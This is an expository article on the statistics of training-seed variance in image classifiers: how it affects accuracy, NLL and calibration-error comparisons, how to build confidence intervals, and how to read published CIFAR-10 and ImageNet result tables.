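Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs with 60,000 different seeds. The mean accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. A researcher who picked the best seed could therefore report over 95% accuracy, with more than 10% fewer errors than the average run.

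To test whether the highest-scoring networks were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The best quarter of the networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. If the scores on a half are roughly normal, those networks were about 0.27 points better than average on the half used to select them, so almost all of their advantage was luck. The best network on one half scored below average on the other.

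Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a similar network with 10,000 seeds, at about 30 seconds per run. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range of 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard notes that the computer vision community would consider a 1.82-point difference a significant improvement. Chance would produce a gap of about this size, because 10,000 draws from a normal distribution typically span 7.7 standard deviations, or 1.77 points here. In 500 longer runs, the mean rose to 90.70% and the standard deviation was 0.20 points. Picard also fine-tuned pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each, and the best and worst runs still differed by about 0.5 points.

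Picard concludes that some seeds are "intrinsically better than others". Jordan's split test is strong evidence against this for fully trained networks, and Picard had no second test set to reveal the problem. The warning about selection is still sound, because researchers who adjust a model many times and keep the best result are unknowingly searching over seeds. If someone tried 100 changes that had no effect, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the best run would beat the average by about 0.37 points.

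Using the same seed for an old and a new method does not remove the randomness from the comparison, because even a tiny change to training can alter a network's predictions almost as much as a new seed does. Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of a 128-epoch run and changed nothing else. The resulting network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of the test images, while networks trained with different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. Varying only the initial weights, with the data order and image augmentation fixed, gave a spread in accuracy of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 when all three varied.

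### Why the spread is smaller than the binomial formula suggests

Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that misclassify image $i$. If mistakes on different images are independent of each other across runs, the number of mistakes is a sum of independent coin flips, each with its own bias, and the variance of the accuracy over $n$ test images is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

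For the 64-epoch networks, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Correctness was also nearly independent within individual pairs of images. For example, the networks classified one image correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. Independence predicts that they would classify both correctly in 21.97% of runs, and they did so in 21.83%. Of the roughly 50 million pairs in the test set, only five differed from the prediction by more than two percentage points.

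Many papers use the binomial formula instead, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which gives 0.22 points for an accuracy of 95% on 10,000 images. This overstates the variation between seeds because the formula assumes that every image is equally hard. The table shows three invented training methods that all average 95% accuracy.

| Mistakes across runs | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% of runs miss each image | 0.22 points |
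| Half the runs miss each of 1,000 images, and no run misses the rest | 0.16 points |
| Every run misses the same 500 images | 0 |

Real networks are closest to the middle row. For two classes, Jordan derives the spread from a calibration property of the collection of runs. Suppose that, among images labeled positive by a share $q$ of the runs, a share $q$ really are positive. A random run is then wrong on these images with probability $2q(1-q)$, and the variance between runs on each image is $q(1-q)$. The variance of the accuracy between seeds is therefore about half the error rate divided by $n$, or roughly half the binomial variance. Jordan tested this estimate on the 511 ways of dividing the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it explained 99.6% of the variation between tasks.

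The binomial formula is instead correct for estimating how far one network's measured accuracy may be from its accuracy on all images of the same kind.

### What remains after averaging over seeds

We can combine the two calculations. For a random image and a random run, the variance of a mistake is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average error rate. It splits into a part that varies between runs and a part that varies between images:

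$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)] + \text{Var}(\varepsilon).$$

With Jordan's error rate of 5.58%, the left side gives a standard deviation of 0.230 points on 10,000 images, and the part between runs gives 0.145. This leaves $\sqrt{0.230^2 - 0.145^2} = 0.178$ points for the choice of images. The table shows the standard error when the mean accuracy over several seeds is used to estimate the method's accuracy on new images, taking the observed 0.149 points as the variation between seeds.

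| Seeds | From the seeds | From the test images | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.178 | 0.232 |
| 3 | 0.086 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.178 | 0.190 |
| 10 | 0.047 | 0.178 | 0.184 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.178 | 0.179 |

Averaging over 100 training runs instead of ten barely improves an estimate of accuracy on new images. If a paper reports 94.42% accuracy with a standard error of 0.015 points from 100 seeds, that standard error applies only to average accuracy on the 10,000 test images used. As an estimate of accuracy on new images, 94.42% is about twelve times less precise.

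The table is a case of a general formula that Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) give in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. If single runs have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the mean of $k$ runs has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

As $k$ grows, the variance approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ instead of zero. Here the runs are correlated because they share their test images, and $\rho$ is about 0.59.

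### When seeds really do differ

Jordan also derives an unbiased estimate of how much the networks' true accuracies differ, meaning their accuracies on all images of the same kind. The estimate subtracts the independent-errors variance from the observed variance and multiplies the result by $n/(n-1)$. For the 64-epoch networks, the estimated standard deviation is only 0.033 points. For a ResNet-18 trained 1,000 times on ImageNet, it is 0.034 points, compared with 0.118 points for the measured accuracies.

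Networks trained with different seeds can really differ when training is short or unstable. After four epochs, the independent-errors formula predicted a spread of 0.22 points, but the actual spread was 0.56, giving an estimated true spread of 0.52 points. Across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the language model BERT on a paraphrase recognition task, the estimated true spread was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger one. Running the larger model many times and keeping the run that does best on validation data can therefore produce a better model, but doing the same with the smaller one mostly overfits the validation set.

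Seeds also matter more under distribution shift. Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet networks had an estimated true spread of 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, and about 0.18 on two other shifted sets. Networks that are almost equally good on ordinary photographs can differ noticeably on drawings, so evaluating on shifted data takes more seeds than evaluating on the standard test set.

### Other sources of variation

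Changing the seed varies only some of the sources of randomness in a test result. Bouthillier and colleagues studied five tasks, including a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 runs for each. Sampling the data caused the most variation. They drew a new training set with replacement from the available images and tested on the images left out, so both sets changed. The spread was close to what the binomial formula predicts, which suggests that the limited number of test images caused most of it. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance as data sampling, about the same as the order of the training data. This is consistent with Jordan's figures, in which the variance between seeds is about 41% of the combined variance for one run.

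Results also vary with settings such as the learning rate, because a repeated search for good values would find different ones. Bouthillier and colleagues ran 20 independent searches with each of three common methods. On average, the searches produced as much variance as the initial weights did. Most papers run one search and then train several seeds with the winning settings, so the differences between their runs don't include variance from the search. Even on the task where this practice worked best, out of five, many runs that varied only the initial weights estimated performance no better than two fully independent repeats, each with its own search. Varying everything except the search, including the data, gave much better estimates, and 100 such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 full repeats.

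They then simulated how often common practices reach the wrong conclusion about which of two methods is better.

| Rule | False improvements | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each | about 10% | about 75% |
| Compare averages of 50 runs against a fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Estimate how often one method beats the other | about 5% | about 30% |

The averaging rule did badly because it required a gain of about two standard deviations, a threshold chosen to match typical published improvements, and so rejected many smaller real gains. The last rule counts the share of paired runs in which the new method wins. It accepts the method if a confidence interval for that share lies entirely above one half and its upper end exceeds 0.75. With normally distributed scores, a share of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about one standard deviation, which is only 0.14 points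 for Jordan's networks. A user may not care about a real gain that small, so reports should give the size of the gain alongside the share.

### Seed variation in NLL and calibration error

Jordan measured only accuracy, but the estimate of the true spread also works for NLL and the Brier score, because its proof holds for any score that averages a penalty over images. It does not work for ECE, which is not such an average.

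*A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied regression, where a model predicts a number, so it provides only indirect evidence about classifiers. It used the continuous ranked probability score, a proper score for predicted distributions over numbers, and repeated every experiment 50 times with a new training set and new initial weights. On Kin8nm, a robot-arm dataset, a network that predicted both a mean and a variance was trained on 500 examples. The typical error of a single run's score, relative to the 50-run average, was 40.4%, and only 14% of runs came within 10% of that average. With 1,000 examples, the spread was only about 4% of the mean.

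For Seoul Bike, a dataset of bicycle rentals, the paper gives an even larger figure of 93.6% at 100 training examples. But its table lists a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.48, which imply about 51%. The paper also reports rank correlations above 0.96 between the variance and the single-run error. A strong correlation is almost guaranteed by definition, because the error is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

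The instability shrank when Zhan and colleagues replaced the usual training loss for predicted variances with a modified one. They also repeated the analysis with the Brier score on four two-class datasets, where the variance fell smoothly as the training set grew. The large errors therefore seem to come from the way regression networks learn variances, and nothing in the paper suggests that CIFAR-10 classifiers share the problem. Zhan and colleagues kept the test set fixed throughout, so their experiments cannot show how much the choice of test data matters.

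Smaller studies have measured the variation between seeds directly for classifiers. Zhao and colleagues ran their recalibration experiments on CIFAR-10 with five seeds. A method that mixes temperature-scaled, raw and uniform probabilities had a mean ECE of 1.64% (standard deviation 0.30 percentage points) and a mean NLL of 0.169 (standard deviation 0.003). The standard deviation was therefore 18% of the mean for ECE and 2% for NLL. For a method that fits a separate temperature for each image, it was 65% of the mean for ECE and 4% for NLL. With five seeds, a ranking by ECE is often much less certain than a ranking by NLL.

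A mean and a standard deviation can hide what happened in individual seeds. On CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues report an average ECE of 4.67% for temperature scaling, with a standard deviation of 4.08, which they attribute to a single seed with a poorly fitting temperature. Four seeds near 2.8% and one near 12%, about the ECE of the uncorrected network, would produce those numbers. On ImageNet, temperature scaling fitted on 25,000 images had an ECE of 6.87% with a standard deviation of 5.60, as if two of the five seeds had received no correction. With only 5,000 images, the ECE was 2.77%. More data should not make a one-parameter fit worse, and the loss has no false minima, so the likelier explanation is that the fitting program sometimes stopped too early. If so, the paper's gap between temperature scaling and the new methods is partly an artefact. Reporting all five values would have shown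 whether some seeds were outliers.

### What "seed" means in a paper

These studies vary different things between runs. On CIFAR-10, Jordan and Picard each train a new network for every seed. In Picard's ImageNet runs, each seed changes the last layer's initialization and the data order but keeps the same pretrained weights, so the spread is probably smaller than it would be with training from scratch. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, each repeat also uses new training data.

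Papers on recalibration often do not retrain the network. Zhao and colleagues state that the seed controls the fitting of the recalibration method. But on ImageNet they used a single pretrained network, and even its uncorrected ECE varied across seeds, with a mean of 12.83% and a standard deviation of 0.19. The seed must therefore also have changed the test images.

Tao and colleagues, who studied calibration against human votes, use the word "seed" in at least two ways in one paper. In their stability table for CIFAR-10H, the seed decides which images are used for fitting and which for evaluation, and the ECE after temperature scaling is 4.25% with a standard deviation of 0.25. In another table, the seeds appear to change only which human votes are used for fitting, and the standard deviation is about 0.01. These standard deviations measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show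 which method is more stable. Neither measures how much the results would change if someone trained the network again.

### Intervals and paired differences

Suppose we train the overconfident version of classifier C with five seeds and recalibrate each network twice, once with temperature scaling and once with a second method. The invented NLLs are as follows.

| Seed | Temperature scaling | Second method | Difference |
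|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.458 | 0.450 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.476 | 0.464 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.452 | 0.444 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.471 | 0.460 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.468 | 0.457 | 0.011 |
| Mean | **0.465** | **0.455** | **0.010** |
| Standard deviation | 0.0098 | 0.0080 | 0.0019 |

The standard deviation $s$ measures how much single runs vary. To compute it, we sum the squared distances from the mean, divide by the number of seeds minus one, and take the square root. The standard error, $s/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ seeds, measures how uncertain the mean is. For temperature scaling it is 0.0098/√5 = 0.0044. Papers print either number after a "±" sign. With five seeds the two differ by a factor of 2.2, so a paper has to say which one it uses.

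A 95% confidence interval for the mean is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. It is larger than the familiar 1.96 because a few runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. The table shows the half-width of this interval. The last column gives the half-width for the difference between two separately trained methods, each with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, as in Jordan's experiment.

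| Seeds | $t$ | Half-width for one mean | Half-width for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.5 $s$ | 0.34 points |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.2 $s$ | 0.22 points |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.7 $s$ | 0.14 points |

Three seeds per method are therefore too few to establish a gain of 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. The interval assumes that scores are roughly normal. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this assumption describes scores well, but it fails when there is an outlier. For the temperature scaling result on CIFAR-100, the interval for ECE would run from −0.4% to 9.7%, although ECE cannot be negative.

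In the example with two recalibration methods, the intervals for the two means overlap heavily. If we ignore that both methods recalibrated the same networks, the interval for the difference includes zero, running from −0.003 to 0.023. But a network with a high NLL under one method also has a high NLL under the other, and taking the difference for each network removes that shared variation. The interval for the mean of the five differences runs from 0.008 to 0.012, which is clear evidence that the second method gives a lower NLL on these test images.

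Pairing by seed works here because each pair contains the same trained network. It does not help when the two methods train separate networks, because those networks diverge even if they start from the same seed. The two methods are still tested on the same images, and images that are hard for one network are usually hard for the other. Suppose one network gets 9,520 of 10,000 images right and another gets 9,480. If exactly 400 images are right for only one of the two, the first network gets 220 of them right and the second gets 180. The accuracy difference of 0.40 percentage points has a standard error of about $\sqrt{400}/10{,}000$, or 0.20 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give 0.31 points.

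With several seeds per method, we can average each image's penalty over the seeds, subtract one method's averages from the other's, and divide the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of images to get a standard error. If errors are nearly independent, as Jordan found, this standard error includes the variation from the choice of images and almost all of the variation between seeds. It leaves out only the small differences in the networks' true quality.

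### Resampling the test images

The bootstrap also gives an interval, without a formula. We draw 10,000 images from the test set with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and compute the score on them. We repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. To compare two classifiers, we score both on the same drawn images and record the difference each time.

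For averages such as accuracy, NLL and the Brier score, the result usually agrees with the standard error computed from the individual penalties. On their 1,000 images, B has an NLL of 0.545 with a standard error of 0.042, and C has an NLL of 0.403 with a standard error of 0.033. If both misclassify the same 100 images, the paired interval for the difference of 0.142 runs from 0.110 to 0.175. Treating the two scores as independent would give a wider interval, from 0.039 to 0.246.

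Classifiers can still be hard to compare by NLL when a few images dominate it. Classifier X, which gave the correct class of one image a probability of one in a million, had a slightly worse NLL than Y on 100 images. A bootstrap resample of 100 images leaves out that image 37% of the time, and X then has a much lower NLL, while Y has the lower NLL in the other resamples. The bootstrap correctly shows that the test set is not enough to tell which classifier has the lower NLL, but 100 images are too few to estimate well how often such extreme mistakes occur.

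ECE needs more care because it is biased upward on finite data, and resampling adds to that bias. For example, the perfectly calibrated classifier with confidences near 0.95 has an average measured ECE of 0.0067 on 10,000 images with 15 equal-mass bins. Its resamples average about 0.0095 because each bin has noise from both the original sample and the resampling. The middle 95% of the resampled values is therefore not a valid interval for the true ECE.

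We can estimate the added bias as the average ECE of the resamples minus the original ECE, and subtract it. In this example, the correction lowers the ECE from 0.0067 to about 0.0039, but the true value is zero, so some bias remains. The difference in ECE between two classifiers is also biased, because the bias is larger for the better-calibrated one. Average confidence minus accuracy does not have this bias, because it is an ordinary average over images.

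Duplicates also cause a problem for test-time cross-validation and V-ECE, which fit on some test images and score on others. If we resample before dividing the images, copies of one image can end up in both the fitting and scoring parts, so we score the fit on labels that were used to produce it. This matters mainly for flexible recalibrators. All copies of an image should go into the same part.

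### Averaging scores or averaging predictions

A researcher with five trained networks can average their scores, which estimates how well a single network performs, or average their predicted distributions and score the result. The second method evaluates a deep ensemble, which is a different and usually better classifier. For example, if two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct class, their NLLs are 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.399. The ensemble assigns that class a probability of 0.7, so its NLL is 0.357.

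Averaging the predicted probabilities of several networks never gives a worse NLL than the average of their individual NLLs, because $-\ln p$ is a convex function of $p$. The same holds for the Brier score, but not for accuracy or ECE. Ensembling can still raise accuracy substantially. Jordan trained networks on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation and got an average accuracy of 87.5%, while a large ensemble of them reached 91.2%. A paper that averages its own method's predictions over five seeds and compares the result with single networks of another method credits its method with the effect of the ensemble.

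An ensemble of five networks has only one score, so measuring how much that score varies between training seeds takes several ensembles with no networks in common. Five such ensembles need 25 training runs. The standard deviation of the five networks' individual scores is usually too large to serve as an estimate of the ensemble's variation.

Ensembles that share members have scores that are too similar. Ten trained networks can form 252 different groups of five, but for a score that behaves like an average over the members, the standard deviation across these groups would be only about 70% of the standard deviation across independently trained ensembles. Splitting the ten networks into two separate ensembles avoids the overlap but leaves only two scores, and the 95% t-interval for their mean then has a half-width of about nine standard deviations.

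## Building and reading a joint table across benchmarks

After running each method with several seeds, researchers usually put the results in a table with one row per method and columns for accuracy, NLL and ECE. Many papers repeat the columns for a second benchmark or for corrupted versions of the same images. These tables are easy to misread because papers bin predictions differently, use "±" for different quantities and sometimes seem to compute two columns from different probabilities.

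### How the three columns came together

The layout goes back to *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which compared an ordinary network, temperature scaling, ensembles of ten networks and several approximate Bayesian methods on images, text and advertising data. It reported accuracy, NLL, the Brier score and ECE, and listed a drawback for each of the last three. NLL, for example, can overweight very small probabilities. Ovadia and colleagues knew that trivial forecasts can get a perfect ECE, but included it because it was popular and intuitive.

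Their definitions show why a table needs notes. They divide the Brier score by the number of classes, which not every paper does. Their printed formula for ECE sorts images into bins by the probability of the labelled class instead of the predicted class. This is probably a notation error, but anyone who followed it literally would get an ECE of 0.18 for the calibrated classifier B. B's 900 correct images would fall in one bin with accuracy 1 and confidence 0.90, and its 100 mistakes in another with accuracy 0 and the same confidence.

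Ovadia and colleagues mainly studied what happens when test data differ from training data. When they rotated or shifted handwritten digits, accuracy fell by similar amounts for every method, but Brier scores differed clearly between methods. One Bayesian method had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary digits and the best Brier score on strongly shifted ones. Their main CIFAR-10 figure shows accuracy and ECE, and the other scores are in an appendix.

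Two years later, Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) released *Uncertainty Baselines*, shared code for such comparisons with 83 baselines covering 19 methods on 9 tasks. Each task has at least five metrics, and results come from multiple seeds. The example figure in their paper again shows only accuracy and ECE, this time on ImageNet. They left out its legend so that readers would not rank methods from it, and referred readers to the online leaderboards instead.

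*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) describes a later library that logs accuracy, ECE, NLL and the Brier score together during training. The library can also save a separate best checkpoint for each metric, because the best epoch for one metric may be a poor one for another. This is useful for research but risky for tables, because a row that takes its accuracy from one checkpoint and its ECE from another combines scores that no single network has.

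### Corrupted test images

The second set of columns usually reports results on CIFAR-10-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich made this dataset by applying noise, blur, pixelation and similar corruptions, each at five levels of intensity, to the CIFAR-10 test images. The labels stay the same, so researchers can compute every score as before. A good classifier loses accuracy on these images, but its confidence should fall with it.

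Papers use different parts of the corrupted test set. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types of corruption at five levels and showed the spread across types at each level. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, used 15 types and reported one number per score. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, used only the highest level. An ordinary network's accuracy on the corrupted images is 79.0% in the 2022 paper and 55.8% in the 2026 one. The two papers used different networks, but most of the gap probably comes from the choice of levels.

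The 750,000 corrupted images come from only 10,000 photographs, each corrupted in fifteen ways at five levels. A photograph that is hard to classify when clean is probably hard in most of its corrupted versions too, so an average over these images is much less precise than one over 750,000 separate photographs.

### A CIFAR-10 table from 2022, row by row

Liu and colleagues proposed SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which makes two changes to a single network. It uses spectral normalization to limit how much each hidden layer can stretch or squeeze the distances between inputs. It also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which becomes less certain as an input gets further from the training data. For an image unlike any seen in training, the predicted distribution should approach equal probabilities for all classes.

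They trained a Wide ResNet, a common image network, with ten seeds per method. "Dropout" in the table means switching off random parts of the network at prediction time and averaging the predictions from ten passes. The ensembles average the predictions of ten networks.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | NLL, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 95.8 ± 0.19 | 0.028 ± 0.002 | 0.183 ± 0.007 | 1.042 ± 0.038 |
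| Spectral normalization only | 96.0 ± 0.17 | 0.027 ± 0.002 | 0.179 ± 0.006 | 1.019 ± 0.027 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 95.8 ± 0.15 | 0.017 ± 0.003 | 0.149 ± 0.006 | 0.761 ± 0.039 |
| SNGP (both) | 95.7 ± 0.14 | 0.017 ± 0.003 | 0.149 ± 0.005 | 0.745 ± 0.026 |
| Dropout | 95.7 ± 0.13 | 0.013 ± 0.002 | 0.145 ± 0.004 | 0.829 ± 0.021 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.4 ± 0.09 | 0.011 ± 0.001 | 0.124 ± 0.001 | 0.768 ± 0.009 |
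| SNGP ensemble | 96.4 ± 0.04 | 0.009 ± 0.001 | 0.114 ± 0.001 | 0.590 ± 0.005 |

The caption gives the number of seeds but does not define "±", which is almost certainly a standard deviation. Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points between seeds, close to the 0.12 to 0.19 that Liu and colleagues print for single networks. If Liu and colleagues' values were standard errors over ten seeds, the standard deviation for the plain network would be 0.60 points, four times what Jordan found.

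SNGP's NLL is 0.034 lower than the plain network's. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(0.007^2 + 0.005^2)/10}$, or about 0.003, so the gain is more than ten times the standard error. The geometric mean of the probability on the correct class rises from 0.83 to 0.86 with SNGP. The plain network's measured accuracy is 0.1 points higher, but the standard error of that difference is 0.07, so ten seeds are too few to determine which model is more accurate.

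Spectral normalization alone barely changes the NLL, and the Gaussian process layer alone gives the same 0.149 as the full method. The gain therefore comes from the Gaussian process layer, and on clean CIFAR-10 images, at least, the data show no benefit from combining the two.

The Gaussian process layer also has a kernel amplitude, which Liu and colleagues say works much like the temperature in temperature scaling, and they chose its value by NLL on validation data. The plain network had no such adjustment, so the comparison has the problem described earlier for Bayesian methods. Temperature scaling lowered the NLL of the ResNet-50 that Zhao and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 from 0.20 to 0.17, about as much as SNGP did. Adding a row for the plain network with a fitted temperature would show how much of SNGP's 0.034 gain comes from the new method.

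Dropout matches or slightly beats SNGP on the clean images, but it needs ten network passes per prediction, while SNGP needs one. The deep ensemble beats both on all three scores but takes ten times as much computation to train. On corrupted images, a single SNGP network has a slightly lower NLL than the deep ensemble (0.745 against 0.768) but is less accurate (79.3% against 80.4%). The SNGP ensemble does much better than both.

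### Better NLL with worse ECE

Liu and colleagues ran the same comparison on ImageNet and on a genomics task of sorting DNA sequences into ten classes of bacteria. The SNGP ensemble has the lowest NLL in the table on both tasks, but a higher ECE than most other methods.

| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | SNGP | 76.1% | 0.013 | 0.930 |
| ImageNet | Deep ensemble | 77.9% | 0.017 | 0.857 |
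| ImageNet | SNGP ensemble | 78.1% | 0.039 | 0.851 |
| Genomics | SNGP | 85.7% | 0.019 | 0.417 |
| Genomics | Deep ensemble | 87.2% | 0.014 | 0.373 |
| Genomics | SNGP ensemble | 88.2% | 0.049 | 0.357 |

These results are compatible because NLL also rewards discrimination, and calibration gaps of this size cost little. Suppose the SNGP ensemble is underconfident by 3.9 points on every ImageNet image, with an accuracy of 78.1% and a confidence of 74.2%. The miscalibration term of the NLL is then

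$$0.781 \ln\frac{0.781}{0.742} + 0.219 \ln\frac{0.219}{0.258} \approx 0.004.$$

The ensemble's NLL is 0.079 lower than a single SNGP network's, about twenty times the estimated increase from miscalibration. On the genomics task, the same calculation gives an increase of about 0.009, against a reduction of 0.060. The true increases may be somewhat higher, because confidence varies across predictions and the same calibration gap raises NLL more at high confidence.

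Ensembling probably raised the ECE on ImageNet and genomics because averaging calibrated forecasts usually makes the result underconfident. The settings that Liu and colleagues list are consistent with this explanation. They tuned a separate kernel amplitude for the ensembles on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where ensembling lowered the ECE, but list only one amplitude each for ImageNet and genomics. However, ensembling also improved calibration on a chatbot benchmark with a single amplitude. Fitting one temperature to the averaged predictions would probably remove most of the extra calibration error and lower the NLL slightly.

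The evidence that the SNGP ensemble has a better NLL than the deep ensemble is stronger on genomics than on ImageNet. On genomics its NLL is 0.016 lower, about three standard errors. On ImageNet the gap is 0.006, and both values have a "±" of 0.01, so the lead is uncertain even with ten seeds.

### Checking whether the columns agree

Accuracy, ECE and NLL constrain one another, so a reader can sometimes tell from the numbers that a row is inconsistent. The CIFAR-10 table in Liu and colleagues also has a row for IsoMax+, which trains a network using the distance between an image's internal features and a learned prototype for each class. The table lists IsoMax+ with an accuracy of 95.6%, an ECE of 0.525 and an NLL of 0.214.

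An ECE of 0.525 at this accuracy means that the network must be severely underconfident. To see how confident it can be at most, split the ECE into a part $u$ from underconfident bins and a part $o$ from overconfident bins. Then

$$u + o = \text{ECE}, \qquad u - o = \text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence},$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{mean confidence} = \text{accuracy} - \text{ECE} + 2o.$$

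Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the gap in an overconfident bin is at most the share of wrong predictions in that bin. Added up over the bins, $o$ is at most the overall error rate, $1 - \text{accuracy}$. Therefore

$$\text{mean confidence} \le 2 - \text{accuracy} - \text{ECE} = 2 - 0.956 - 0.525 = 0.519.$$

The probability of the correct class on any image is at most the confidence, because the confidence is the largest probability. Its average is therefore also at most 0.519. Since $-\ln p$ is convex, the average penalty is at least the penalty at the average probability:

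$$\text{NLL} \ge -\ln 0.519 = 0.656.$$

The printed NLL is 0.214, about a third of the smallest possible value. That gap is too large to come from rounding, and the bound holds for any choice of bins, for single runs and for averages over seeds, so the ECE and NLL columns cannot both be correct for the same probabilities.

The CIFAR-100 row for IsoMax+ also looks wrong. Liu and colleagues describe the method's predictions as underconfident. If they are underconfident in every bin, the mean confidence is the accuracy minus the ECE, or 0.773 − 0.663 = 0.110. The NLL must then be at least 2.21, but the table gives 1.289.

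A plausible explanation is that the two columns use logits on different scales. Multiplying the logits by a constant for the NLL but not for the ECE would produce numbers like these. This is an inference from the numbers, since Liu and colleagues mention no change of scale in describing IsoMax+ or their evaluation. Until someone reruns the method, this row is not a sound basis for judging its calibration.

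The bound restricts mean confidence only when accuracy and ECE sum to more than 1. For the plain network they sum to 0.986, so the limit is above 1 and excludes no possible value.

A rougher check works for the chatbot benchmark, in which a language model sorts customers' requests into 150 types. The plain network has an accuracy of 96.5% and an NLL of 3.559. If both numbers came from the same requests and correct predictions added nothing to the NLL, the mistakes would need an average NLL of about 102, which means a probability of about $10^{-44}$ on the correct class. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on requests that belong to one of the 150 types, but calibration on a set that also contains requests belonging to none of them. The NLL was presumably computed on that larger set, which would probably explain the mismatch.

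The "±" values in a table can also be implausible. In the ImageNet table, nearly every accuracy has a "±" of 0.01. Jordan's ImageNet networks had a standard deviation of 0.118 percentage points, so the standard error over ten seeds would be about 0.037. A "±" of 0.01 percentage points is too small to be either, and 0.01 as a fraction would be a full percentage point, which is too large.

### CIFAR-10 results in 2026

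Zamyatin and colleagues tested BatchEnsemble, a substitute for a deep ensemble that uses fewer computing resources. Its members share one set of weights, and each member rescales them with a few parameters of its own. The researchers trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs with five seeds, following the protocol of Ovadia and colleagues. They report "±" as the half-width of a 95% t-interval for the mean.

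| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 0.034 ± 0.003 | 0.237 ± 0.003 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8 ± 0.1 | 0.032 ± 0.001 | 0.230 ± 0.006 |
| Dropout | 93.6 ± 0.1 | 0.021 ± 0.002 | 0.210 ± 0.007 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2 ± 0.1 | 0.007 ± 0.002 | 0.152 ± 0.003 |

BatchEnsemble lowers the NLL by 0.007, which is barely distinguishable from zero with only five seeds and is a twelfth of the deep ensemble's reduction of 0.085. Zamyatin and colleagues also measured how much the members' predictions differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all members give the same distribution. It was 0.002 for BatchEnsemble and 0.037 for the deep ensemble. They recommend adding a column for this divergence to the usual ones, since it shows whether an ensemble's members differ at all. They also point out that earlier, more favourable results for BatchEnsemble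 came from larger networks and longer training.

Suteu and Şerban (2026) took a similar approach in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*. The four members of their ensemble share almost everything and differ mainly in how strongly they use each internal feature. A training penalty controls how different they become. The deep ensembles in their table also have four members.

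| Network | Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Single network | 94.0% | 0.035 | 0.238 |
| ResNet-18 | BatchEnsemble | 92.9% | 0.031 | 0.257 |
| ResNet-18 | Deep ensemble | 95.1% | 0.008 | 0.156 |
| ResNet-18 | Their ensemble | 93.9% | 0.007 | 0.185 |
| Wide ResNet | Single network | 95.4% | 0.029 | 0.200 |
| Wide ResNet | BatchEnsemble | 95.6% | 0.027 | 0.206 |
| Wide ResNet | Deep ensemble | 95.8% | 0.013 | 0.143 |
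| Wide ResNet | Their ensemble | 96.0% | 0.008 | 0.127 |

The two papers report similar values for the single ResNet-18 and the deep ensemble, which suggests that these are dependable reference values. The results differ more for the Wide ResNet that Liu and colleagues also used. Their plain network had an NLL of 0.183, against 0.200 here. This difference between two versions of the same baseline is half of SNGP's gain, so comparing a method's NLL from one paper with a baseline from another is unreliable.

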